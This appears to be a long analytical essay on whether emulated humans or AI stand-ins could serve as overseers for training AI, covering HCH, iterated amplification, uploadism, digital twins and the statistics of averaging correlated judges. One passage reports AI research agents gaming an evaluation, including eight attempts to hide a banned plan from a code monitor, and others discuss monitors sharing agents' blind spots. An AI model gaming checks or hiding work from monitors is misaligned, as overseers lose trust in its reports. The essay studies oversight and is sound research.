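The top Dagny reads the contents page and sends each of forty copies the few pages about one drug. The copy who gets warfarin, a blood thinner, reads that combining it with the new drug is safe, based on one trial described on page 212. She has two doubts and sends each to a further copy. The first checks whether the new drug slows the enzyme that clears warfarin from the body, and finds from the laboratory data that it does at high doses. The second checks whether the trial used the dose that patients will take, and finds that it used a quarter of that dose. These two copies can't consult anyone, so there are only two levels of consultation. The warfarin copy reports that the pages do not support their conclusion.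 The top Dagny receives 39 reassuring answers and one bad one, and replies that nobody should rely on the analysis until someone has tested the full dose alongside warfarin. The process took 43 Dagnys at most an hour each.

It worked because the warfarin copy thought to ask about the dose. If no copy of Dagny knows that a certain enzyme matters, none will ask about it, however many there are. Splitting the work this way would also have missed a danger that arises only when a patient takes three of the drugs at once, since no copy saw three chapters. Researchers have begun to test how often people can split a hard question without missing things like these.

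HCH avoids much of what could go wrong with a person who spends centuries in a box. Each copy works for at most an hour, which is too short a time to go mad or drift far from the ordinary Dagny. The drawback is that the copies learn nothing from one another except what fits into the answers they get back. An emulated Dagny's operators could build a few levels directly by starting forks from one snapshot, but if every copy asked forty questions, five levels would require 105 million Dagnys.

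### Iterated amplification

Christiano proposed iterated amplification as a way to approximate HCH without emulating anyone. It uses trained models in place of the copies and works with a biological Dagny. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a model, M₀, to answer easy questions as Dagny would.
2. Dagny takes harder questions, splits them, sends the pieces to many copies of M₀ and combines the answers. This is the amplification step, since Dagny with helpers can answer more than Dagny alone.
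3. Developers train a new model, M₁, to give in one go the answer that Dagny and her helpers reached together. This step is called distillation.
4. Dagny takes still harder questions with M₁ as her helper, the developers train M₂ on the results, and so on.

If every distillation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree, and the developers would never have to run the whole tree at once. The developers can train a model on examples of Dagny's splitting, so she doesn't have to do all of it herself.

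Distillation is never perfect, and its errors can multiply. Suppose M₀ gets each small question wrong 1% of the time, and a result needs forty correct answers. The result is then right only 67% of the time. If M₁ learns to match that accuracy and the next round also needs forty correct answers, the chance of getting them all is about one in ten million. In practice, one wrong answer is less likely to spoil the result, and Dagny can ask the same question several times in different words. Comparing the replies helps with random errors but not with mistakes the model always makes, some of which will be Dagny's own.

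In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and his colleagues recommend pushing amplification as far as it will go, because it helps overseers better understand what an AI is doing. They do not expect it to be enough in the worst case. A model could learn something about the world that no group of people could understand, however they divided up the work, and would then know more than its overseers again. They acknowledge in the report's notes that someone might show that people doing science together can learn anything that training can find, which would remove this objection.

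### Wyeth's uploadism

In iterated amplification, a model learns to stand in for Dagny. If it became good enough at this, it might be hard to say how it differed from an emulation of her. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, argued that this resemblance is to be expected. He suspects that any method that really aligns a powerful AI with a person will build an emulation of that person in the process. He calls this view uploadism, after "uploading", the common word for making such an emulation.

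Wyeth starts by arguing that a more capable mind can, in principle, be aligned with a less capable one. One could scan a person's brain and run a faster emulation of it, which would be more capable than the original and, in at least some cases, would still want what the original wants. Wyeth says that he would not exploit his own emulation, and that as an emulation he would not scheme against his original, even at a much higher speed. He hypothesizes that this is essentially the only example of such alignment.

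He divides it into two claims, each with a weak and a strong form.

| Claim | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Emulation and original can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point that the emulation serves only the wishes the original had before the upload |
| Upload necessity | In practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless it contains an emulation of her, openly or implicitly | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation |

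Uploadism holds if both claims do, and it is only as strong as the weaker one. Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. He thinks strong sufficiency holds approximately for some people but not others, and finds strong necessity reasonably plausible for nearly everyone.

The support for sufficiency is introspection, mostly by one man. He admits that torture could turn nearly any emulation against its original, and that an emulation would drift away from the original unless it kept studying that person. Salamon's and Shulman's worries about emulations under competitive pressure also apply. Still, weak sufficiency requires very little, and it is hard to believe that an emulated Dagny who was treated decently would not care whether the biological Dagny lived or died.

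Wyeth's main argument that an emulation is necessary is that people's values refer to the people who hold them. He wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them. He thinks such values are about as complicated as the mind that has them, so nothing simpler could stand in for that mind. He also gives the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to help a person while learning what she wants from her behaviour. The AI might never need to know how she bends her wrist when she flosses, but to predict what she would want in all the situations a powerful AI might face, it would have to keep improving its model of her until the model amounted to an emulation.

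On this view, alignment is a gradual form of uploading. A program watches a person, learns about psychology and the physics of brains, and acts on its best guess of what she wants, which it keeps improving. In the limit, it reflects her completely. Safety properties such as corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, are needed to stop the program from killing her before this process is complete.

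Wyeth knows of no airtight mathematical argument for or against any of this. He considers parents and children, friends and committed altruists as possible counterexamples, since they care about each other without being copies. He replies that they do so imperfectly and with the help of detailed models of each other. I find this less than convincing, because it shows that caring takes a good model, not a complete one. Dagny's AI can give a patient what he wants from his medicines without a model of his childhood. The claim that a complete model is needed is much more plausible for an AI that will arrange a person's whole future, which is the case Wyeth has in mind.

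He also proposes doing the gradual version by training a model to imitate a person. Yudkowsky had argued that this is more dangerous than it looks, because an alien actress who can predict exactly what someone will do has to be smarter than that person. Dagny produces one reply at a time, but a model learning to imitate her has to estimate how likely she was to give each possible reply, which may require simulating her many times. Training might therefore produce something that predicts her but is more capable than she is and has unknown aims of its own.

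Wyeth accepts the argument and looks for a way round it. If a process has no randomness, predicting it takes no more computation than running it. So he would give the model recordings of Dagny's brain from just before she acts, which would make her choices nearly certain. At first the model could read off a choice she had already made. The trainers would then supply older and older recordings, so that the model would have to learn the steps her brain takes between the recording and the choice. He would start from an untrained model rather than a large language model, so that if training failed, the resulting model would probably not be much cleverer than she is.

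Nobody has tried this on a person, and current recordings capture very little of a living brain, so most of the model of Dagny would be guesswork. Wyeth also concedes that an AI built this way would scale much worse than the ones companies now train, so the plan works best if the world pauses the more dangerous research.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about philosophical problems in AI safety, asked what made strong necessity true. He suspected the answer was a view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether there are facts about them.

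People start out with emotions, drives and vague or circular moral intuitions, but a machine would need definite preferences. On one view, there are facts about the right way to derive such preferences from that starting point, so researchers could in principle discover these facts and apply them to an AI without emulating anybody. On another view, there are no such facts, and a person can only think until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her own psychology. Emulating her may then be the only way to find out what she values. Dai pointed out that the first view could reverse Wyeth's conclusion. An emulated Dagny might lack the ability or the interest to discover the right method, in which case a perfectly aligned successor might have to be something other than an emulation.

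Wyeth said he thought the second view was basically right. Dai then asked whether anyone should base a plan for aligning AI on a position that philosophers dispute and are unlikely to agree on in time.

Wyeth answered that his plan does not depend on the second view. If there is a correct method that only some people can find, the uploads who find it will prosper. If none of them can find it directly, they will have plenty of time to build an AI that can, once the present danger has passed. If that is also impossible, nobody else's plan would have done better. This defence of the plan seems right to me, but it doesn't support strong necessity, which does depend on the second view. Someone can think that emulating people is a good way to survive without believing that it is the only way to align an AI.

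Dai also worried that people who control the resources of whole stars or galaxies might do something terrible with them or waste them. Wyeth suggested choosing the first uploads for philosophical ability. Dai replied that this would make them unrepresentative, since philosophical ability tends to go with atheism, for example, and that many people would oppose the plan for that reason. He preferred to pause AI until researchers understand how philosophical progress works, and then build an assistant that is very good at it. He thought uploading carefully chosen people was also somewhat acceptable, but a lot scarier. Wyeth agreed that terrible outcomes were a serious danger, which a society of emulations would have to prevent by governing itself well. He was much less troubled by wasting 10 or 20% of what the universe could offer, since his own aim was not to die.

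## The case that emulation adds little

Both cases so far assume that an emulated person could do something for AI alignment that a designed AI could not. There are three main reasons to doubt this. Designed AI is software too, so operators can already copy it, reset it and look inside it. Language models can already answer some questions much as a particular person would. An emulation would also have the faults of the person it was copied from, which engineers would not choose to build into a designed AI.

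### Copying and resetting an AI overseer

Starting Dagny from an eight o'clock snapshot would take a brain scan and probably decades of neuroscience, but people already start language models from a snapshot every day. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so every new conversation begins from the same state, thousands can run at once, and nothing carries over from a conversation unless someone stores it. Its operators can also log every number it computes. A company that wants a judge with these properties for its medicines AI can already use a language model.

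AI systems have also begun to do the kind of research that Salamon hoped fast emulated people would do. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an AI agent that corrects safety faults in language models with very little human help. These faults include political bias and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns a problem closer to oversight itself. People will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study this by training a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI agents propose ideas for this and run the experiments, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

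The most detailed test came in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults of language models, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train a small model for about half an hour, and send the model to a separate evaluator. All five could read each other's results.

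For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a score from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction closed on each of three to five benchmarks. For two benchmarks with fractions of 0.8 and 0.2, this is the square root of their product, or 0.4. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the whole score is zero, so an agent gets no credit for fixing a fault on one test and ignoring it on the others.

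The leading method also beat the untrained model on all ten faults on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the people covered, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, and they cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the humans.

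In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only those ten faults. Still, a sceptic can fairly question whether it is worth waiting until the 2040s for emulated researchers.

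### An AI judge needs aligning too

Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. They left out problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. On such work, they cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous, because flawed human judgement would let the automated researchers' errors pass. People had decided what counts as deception and built tests for it before any agent started. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise.

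AI judges did most of the supervising in the August study. They graded many of the free-form answers and checked the agents' code before it ran. The code monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may well have shared their blind spots. A later check flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became the reported method for any fault. But the 39 are only the attempts the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

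The main reply to the sceptic is that the operators would have to align an AI judge before they could use it in place of a human one to align the medicines AI. A model trained on Dagny's choices would have the same faults as any reward model, and the operators could check its verdicts against hers only on questions she can answer. If it approved an analysis that she couldn't follow, she couldn't tell whether it had detected something she missed or had learned to favour long analyses.

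An emulated Dagny would start with Dagny's values because she would be a copy of someone who has them. Her operators would have a different kind of problem, which is checking whether the copy is accurate. Neuroscientists could test an emulation method on animals by comparing the emulation's behaviour with the animal's earlier behaviour. The check would be weaker for a person, since after a destructive scan the operators could compare the emulated Dagny only with records of the living one and her family's memories. Good work on the pharmacy questions would prove little about her values because, as Bostrom noted, values may be harder to copy than skills.

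How much this advantage is worth depends on whether a judge needs human values. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith considers the worry that AI systems have alien drives, which will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful or meet unfamiliar situations. He takes the worry seriously but finds it less pressing for AI of intermediate capability, which could help with safety research, mainly because developers don't have to give such systems long-term goals. An AI that compares two answers about ibuprofen and wants nothing beyond that might judge them well without caring about anything Dagny cares about. The emulation would then keep its advantage only on questions where the right answer depends on values nobody has written down, and its accuracy is hardest to check on those questions.

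### Language models as stand-ins for particular people

Developers who want a particular person's judgement may not need a brain scan either. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 people, chosen to represent the US population, and had an AI interview each of them for two hours about their lives and opinions. They then put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

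The participants and their simulations took the same surveys and played the same economic games. The participants did all of it again two weeks later, because people don't always agree with themselves. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Random guessing would score about 27%. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, so the simulations did

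68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

as well as the people themselves. The well-known figure of 85% is this ratio, and people sometimes mistake it for the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations based only on age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the interview was worth about 14 points.

The self-consistency figure is also a rough guide to how well an emulation could do. A faithful copy of Dagny would waver as she does, so on questions like these it shouldn't be expected to match her much more than 80% of the time. In autumn 2026 Park and colleagues revised their study, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding participants' survey answers to the interviews, with duplicated questions removed. In a check on 200 participants, the simulations matched the person 73% of the time and the people matched themselves 80%, which leaves about seven points for an emulation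 to gain.

However, these are survey questions of a kind that Americans have been answering for decades. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personality, calls the 2024 result the strongest evidence that such a copy can resemble its target, but notes that it covers only questionnaires and short tasks. The study did not test whether a participant's friends could tell the simulation from the person, or track the likeness over time. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park compared a simulation to a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer. Such a friend might predict most of Dagny's choices at the pharmacy without being able to do her job.

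### What digital twins miss

Researchers often call a language model set up to imitate one person a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article. The paper measures accuracy as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 gets 0.833.

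| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is only slightly better than the 0.73 achieved by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers get 0.63. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 study computed its correlations differently, across questions for one person. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that pharmacists should check for drug interactions and strongly disagrees that they should sell antibiotics to anyone who asks. A model that gives every pharmacist the average answer will correlate almost perfectly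 with Dagny across those two questions, without capturing how she differs from her colleagues.

The twins also varied less than real people, relied on demographic stereotypes, and made more rational choices. Even for estimating the average person's answer, they were only about as good as asking ten people.

The revised simulations of Park and colleagues reduced most of these distortions, typically by about half. Their predictions did not improve in the economic games, in which participants divided real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants differed from their own choices two weeks earlier by 0.21 on average. The simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An interview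 would record that Dagny believes in telling patients hard truths, but it might not show whether she does so when there is a queue at the counter, and an overseer's judgements might depend on such behaviour.

The interviews answered only about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relied on what people in general are like. The imitation of the diarist had the same weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested whether twins could replace some of the human data in experiments. It cautions that its results don't show that twins would work on new topics, and that the models may have seen the classic experiments during training.

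These limits matter less than they might seem to for ordinary training, because developers usually pool the judgements of many overseers and don't need any one of them to be Dagny. They matter much more for indirect normativity, where an AI's whole goal might depend on what Dagny would conclude after five centuries of thought. No survey comes close to covering that question. An emulation's answer couldn't be verified either, but the emulation would at least reach it by the processes she would have used. A sceptic can reasonably expect twins to keep improving long before anyone emulates a human, but current results give no reason to think they will improve on questions like this one.

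### Copying human faults

A perfect emulation of Dagny would also reproduce the flaws in her judgement. Some of these are familiar, such as her grudge against a painkiller. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (December 2018), Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of two deeper problems found in machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool them, such as a photograph that a classifier mislabels after changes too small for a person to see. Dai thought that even an aligned AI might trigger such failures in human values.

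People's sense of what is good comes from evolution and upbringing, which prepared them for a narrow range of situations. An AI could show Dagny thousands of possible futures to find the one she likes best. Her favourite might be very good, or it might be the one that best exploits some quirk in her judgement, as a flattering answer does on a smaller scale. Dai also noted that in a contest to manipulate people's values, AIs with simple goals would have the advantage over AIs whose users have complicated values and are unsure about morality.

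Emulation would put Dagny in even stranger conditions, in which no human's values have been tested. She would have no biological body, and she might meet forty copies of herself or learn that she had lived through the same morning 300 times.

According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. A preference for one's own group, for example, might have helped our ancestors survive whether or not it was right, and a good emulation would preserve it in full. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires dealing with these arguments.

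But so would an AI judge trained on human choices. Dai has suggested two ways to use AI against human failings. People could transfer power to new AI systems designed from the ground up to be safe, or use AI to support their own safeguards, such as moral reflection. The first requires somebody to decide what safe values are, and for now only people can do that.

One reader disagreed with Dai, arguing that reflection is the unsafe part and that basic instincts are the check on it. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people, but feel in his gut that this is wrong. If the reader is right, an emulation has an advantage over a digital twin built from interviews, because the emulation would have the gut reaction, while an interview records only what people say about theirs. Christiano's plan for centuries of reflection would also be riskier.

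### Uploads and other people's interests

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that having human values does not make a person aligned with human values, because wanting things for yourself is very different from wanting what is good for everybody else. Dearnaley thinks many supporters of uploading make the basic mistake of assuming otherwise. Stalin had human desires, but they did little good for the citizens of Russia, and people would not have invented locks if they were aligned with one another.

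A fully aligned agent, as Dearnaley describes it, would want nothing for itself and would try to survive only so that it could go on helping. No human meets that standard, not even a very good parent. Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience and would be less dangerous than an AI with completely alien goals. But uploads could copy themselves, run faster and perhaps make themselves smarter, and he thinks whoever got furthest ahead would probably rule everyone else, including most other uploads. He considers uploading without aligned AI more likely to end in catastrophe than AI without uploading. He thinks uploads would be safe only in a society where an aligned AI, smarter than any of them, enforced the law, so alignment would have to be solved before uploading, contrary to the hope that uploads will solve it.

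This counts heavily against Turchin's plan to make the first emulation a global police force. It counts less against an emulated Dagny who compares pairs of answers, has no control over money or machines, and isn't allowed to alter herself. Her selfishness is ordinary, and employers have long experience with it. It could still distort some of her judgements. If the AI she trains starts advising on how long operators should keep emulations running, the operators would need other judges for those answers, because she and every fork of her have a stake in them.

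Dearnaley's own solution also needs an aligned AI to exist first. Until then, human judgement has to come from biological or emulated people who aren't aligned with everyone else.

### Control over goals

Carl Shulman, who proposed the superorganisms made of copies, later compared emulations with designed systems more directly in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. They consider how an institution could use AI to pursue a fixed goal for a very long time. They agree that human brain emulations would be a straightforward way to build AI that shares its creators' goals in great detail.

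Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see two problems with relying on emulated people to pursue a fixed goal. Some human goals refer to the person who has them, so two copies of one person could come into conflict because each wants her own happiness. People's values also drift unnecessarily. Institutions might modify emulations to be more dedicated, or control them strictly, but the three expect newly designed systems to eventually allow more control. A person nearly always wants things besides her assigned goal, such as survival, status or sex. Engineers who understood how to instil a particular goal could build a system that pursued it more single-mindedly and whose thoughts its supervisors could read.

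This judgement assumes that engineers have that understanding. The three authors write that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. They expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and investment, partly because they consider an easier version of it. In that version, the AI need only be about as capable as a person, and a dominant institution could keep unaligned competitors off the market while its researchers used slow, expensive methods. Today's AI companies don't have those advantages. Greater control also helps only if developers know what goal to install.

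So an emulation's ready-made values would be most useful before researchers learn to control designed systems. But Forethought's three authors also expect designed AI that can match people at every task to arrive before emulations, and forecasts for both technologies mostly support this. Unless AI development pauses for a long time, as Wyeth would prefer, emulated overseers probably won't be available when people most need them.

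## Does copying a judge improve the judgement?

Emulated overseers may arrive too late to train the first advanced AI, but once operators have an emulated overseer, they can copy her like any other software. Copying her gives them more judgements, but whether it gives them better ones depends on how many of her errors the copies share. Nobody can measure this for emulated copies yet, but psychologists have asked the same person a question more than once, and AI researchers have compared the mistakes that language models make as judges.

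### A billion judgements

Suppose developers want a billion comparisons that take one minute each. Dagny, the emulated pharmacist, would need about 1,900 years working nonstop. A million forks of her would each need 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours. Nobody reads carefully for that long, so the operators would do better to start ten million forks from her rested eight o'clock snapshot and have each work for 100 minutes. The total computation would be about the same.

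Biological people could also produce a billion judgements. A full-time employee works roughly 120,000 minutes a year, so at one judgement a minute, about 8,300 of them would finish in a year. But it would be hard to find 8,300 pharmacists who can read a drug trial critically and are willing to compare chatbot answers all day. Copying adds most where few people have the necessary skill.

Copying would also let developers collect judgements during training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human labels are expensive and that developers typically collect them separately from training. As training changes the AI, its answers become less like the ones people judged. Forks could judge new answers as the AI writes them, which only AI judges can now do at the scale training requires.

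All of this depends on emulation that is fast and needs little hardware. The simulation of 86 billion neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues describe ran at least 65 times slower than real time. At that speed, a 17-hour shift would take at least 46 days, and a million forks running at once would need a million such computers.

More judgements also make the reward model match the judge more closely. When it has only a few thousand of Dagny's comparisons, many of its errors come from guessing wrongly what she would say. After a billion, most of its remaining errors would be copies of her own mistakes.

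### Averaging the copies

Suppose Dagny has to estimate a quantity, for example the percentage of patients whom a new drug will make drowsy. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, write the error of such an estimate as a sum:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the shared bias, the amount by which people in general are wrong. Dagny's personal bias, u, is how far she differs from people in general, and it stays the same every time she answers. The momentary noise, v, changes from one answer to the next. We take u to have mean zero and variance τ² across people, and v to have mean zero and variance σ² across occasions.

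To get the expected squared error, square the sum and take the average. Terms such as 2uv average to zero because noise and personal bias are independent. One estimate from a randomly chosen person therefore has an expected squared error of

μ² + τ² + σ²

Now the operators average the estimates of n forks of that person. Every fork has the same μ and the same u, so averaging leaves both in place. The noise differs from fork to fork, and the average of n independent noise terms has variance σ²/n. The result is

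n forks of one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/n

If they instead average m different people, the personal biases differ too and partly cancel:

m different people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/m

Suppose shared bias accounts for 20% of the expected squared error of a single estimate, and personal bias and noise account for 40% each.

| Number of estimates averaged | Forks of one person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
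| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.208 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Averaging the judgements of unlimited forks of one judge is as accurate as averaging those of 1 + σ²/τ² different people, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each judgement and τ² is the variance of personal bias. When the two variances are equal, unlimited forks only match two people.

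Operators with several emulated people could average the judgements of n forks of each of m people, which gives an expected squared error of μ² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn). In the example, unlimited forks of ten people leave an error of 0.24, the same as twenty people who each judge once.

These formulas describe a person picked at random. If the operators found someone whose personal bias was close to zero, unlimited forks of her would bring the error down to 0.2, as low as any crowd could get. They would need questions with known answers to find her, and someone unbiased on those questions may still be biased on the rest.

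A personal bias is not always an error. Under indirect normativity, an AI's goal might be whatever Dagny in particular would conclude, so her differences from other people would be part of what the developers want to know. Averaging her forks' judgements would remove the noise but keep those differences, whereas averaging her judgements with strangers' would remove them.

Overseers usually choose between two answers, so forks of an overseer would decide by majority vote. If each fork independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of eleven picks it 92% of the time. If some bias cuts that chance to 40%, the majority picks it only 25% of the time. Voting makes the group more likely to pick whichever answer the overseer usually picks, whether or not it is right. A reward model already averages out some random errors, because it fits one set of scores to thousands of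 choices and slips on similar questions tend to cancel. Repeated judging is therefore more useful for a single important decision, such as whether to approve a plan.

The fork formula also assumes that each fork has her own noise. If nothing differs between the forks, they all give the same answer, so a thousand are no more informative than one. To make the noise vary, the operators could give the forks different random numbers, change the order of the answers being judged, or let each fork live through a different day before she judges. Nobody knows how much of a person's natural variation any of these methods would reproduce.

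### Asking one person twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked all eight again, some people immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially for those who had waited. Steegen and three colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study. According to van Dolder and van den Assem, the benefit of waiting did not replicate.

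Their own dataset is much larger. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to a Dutch casino chain could guess the number of small objects in a transparent container. Those who guessed closest shared €100,000. The three contests produced nearly 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once. Because the guesses ranged so widely, van Dolder and van den Assem measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where guessing double the true number is as large an error as guessing half.

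In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for people's first guesses, 2.73 for their second, and 2.47 for the average of the two. Further guesses improved the average less and less. Averaging ten guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.63 to 1.96 different people, depending on the year and the sample. Extrapolating to unlimited guesses from one person gave an equivalent of 1.59 to 2.06 people.

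Some of that gain came from learning, since people's later guesses were better. Averaging the guesses in random order removed the effect of learning, and unlimited guesses from one person were then worth only 1.46 to 1.57 people. This implies that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise. The worked example treated the two as equal, so it overstated the benefit of copying. If shared bias stays at 0.2 but personal bias is twice the noise, unlimited forks leave an error of 0.73 instead of 0.60.

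In the contests, averaging two guesses from the same person helped more when the guesses were further apart in time. The errors of two guesses made at the same moment had a correlation of more than 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16 to 18%. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. The part of the noise that carries over from one guess to the next halves roughly every eight days. Even with unlimited guesses and endless waits between them, one person's average would be only as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

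A fork falls somewhere between these cases. Unlike someone guessing twice in a row, she can't remember the other answers, but she starts with the mood and recent thoughts from the snapshot. If those thoughts cause much of the noise, forks that judge straight after starting will mostly repeat one another. The operators could let them live separately for three weeks first. Each fork would need three weeks of computing at normal speed, or half an hour at 1,000 times the speed of a person.

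Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, stress that averaging a person's guesses helps only if the guesses are not redundant. Other experiments found larger gains when people based their second guess on different knowledge or assumptions. Operators could encourage such differences by asking each fork to suppose that the obvious answer is wrong and work out why.

The contests also show that averaging can't fix an error the whole crowd shares. In 2015 the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was 41,278, which was 86% too high for a container that held 22,186 casino chips. Adding forks or players would not have changed that. Many real judgements also have more sources of personal bias than counting objects in a glass, and Van Dolder and Van den Assem expect averaging one person's repeated guesses to help even less there. They think the method is useful mainly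 when only one person knows enough to judge, as in strictly personal matters or extreme specialisms.

### Panels of AI judges

Language models are the only judges that anyone can copy today, and developers often combine the verdicts of several models. The value of combining them depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made the same mistakes more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their companies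 and designs differed. When one of these models served as judge, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The effect remained after controlling for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more like each other's. That is worrying for oversight, because people will rely on AI judges most when the mistakes are too subtle to see themselves.

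A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges for a panel of K:

effective judges = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower estimate in its title. As the number of judges, K, grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.21 can never be equivalent to more than about 4.8 independent judges.

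The same limit applies to forks. In the worked example, leaving shared bias aside, the errors of two forks of Dagny have a correlation of 0.5, so the limit is 1/0.5, or two judges. The comparison with AI panels is loose, because the panels' figures include mistakes that nearly every judge makes. Still, a company that wants independent opinions would probably get more from ten different AI models than from ten forks of one pharmacist, and more still from ten different pharmacists. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

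Having the same model answer again doesn't restore variety. In another study that Kim and colleagues cite, changing a model's randomness settings did not fix the sameness of its outputs. If brains work similarly, giving Dagny's forks different random numbers would do little by itself. But language models are weak evidence about brains, and the casino players did vary from one guess to the next.

Mixing different kinds of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade answers against a list of criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

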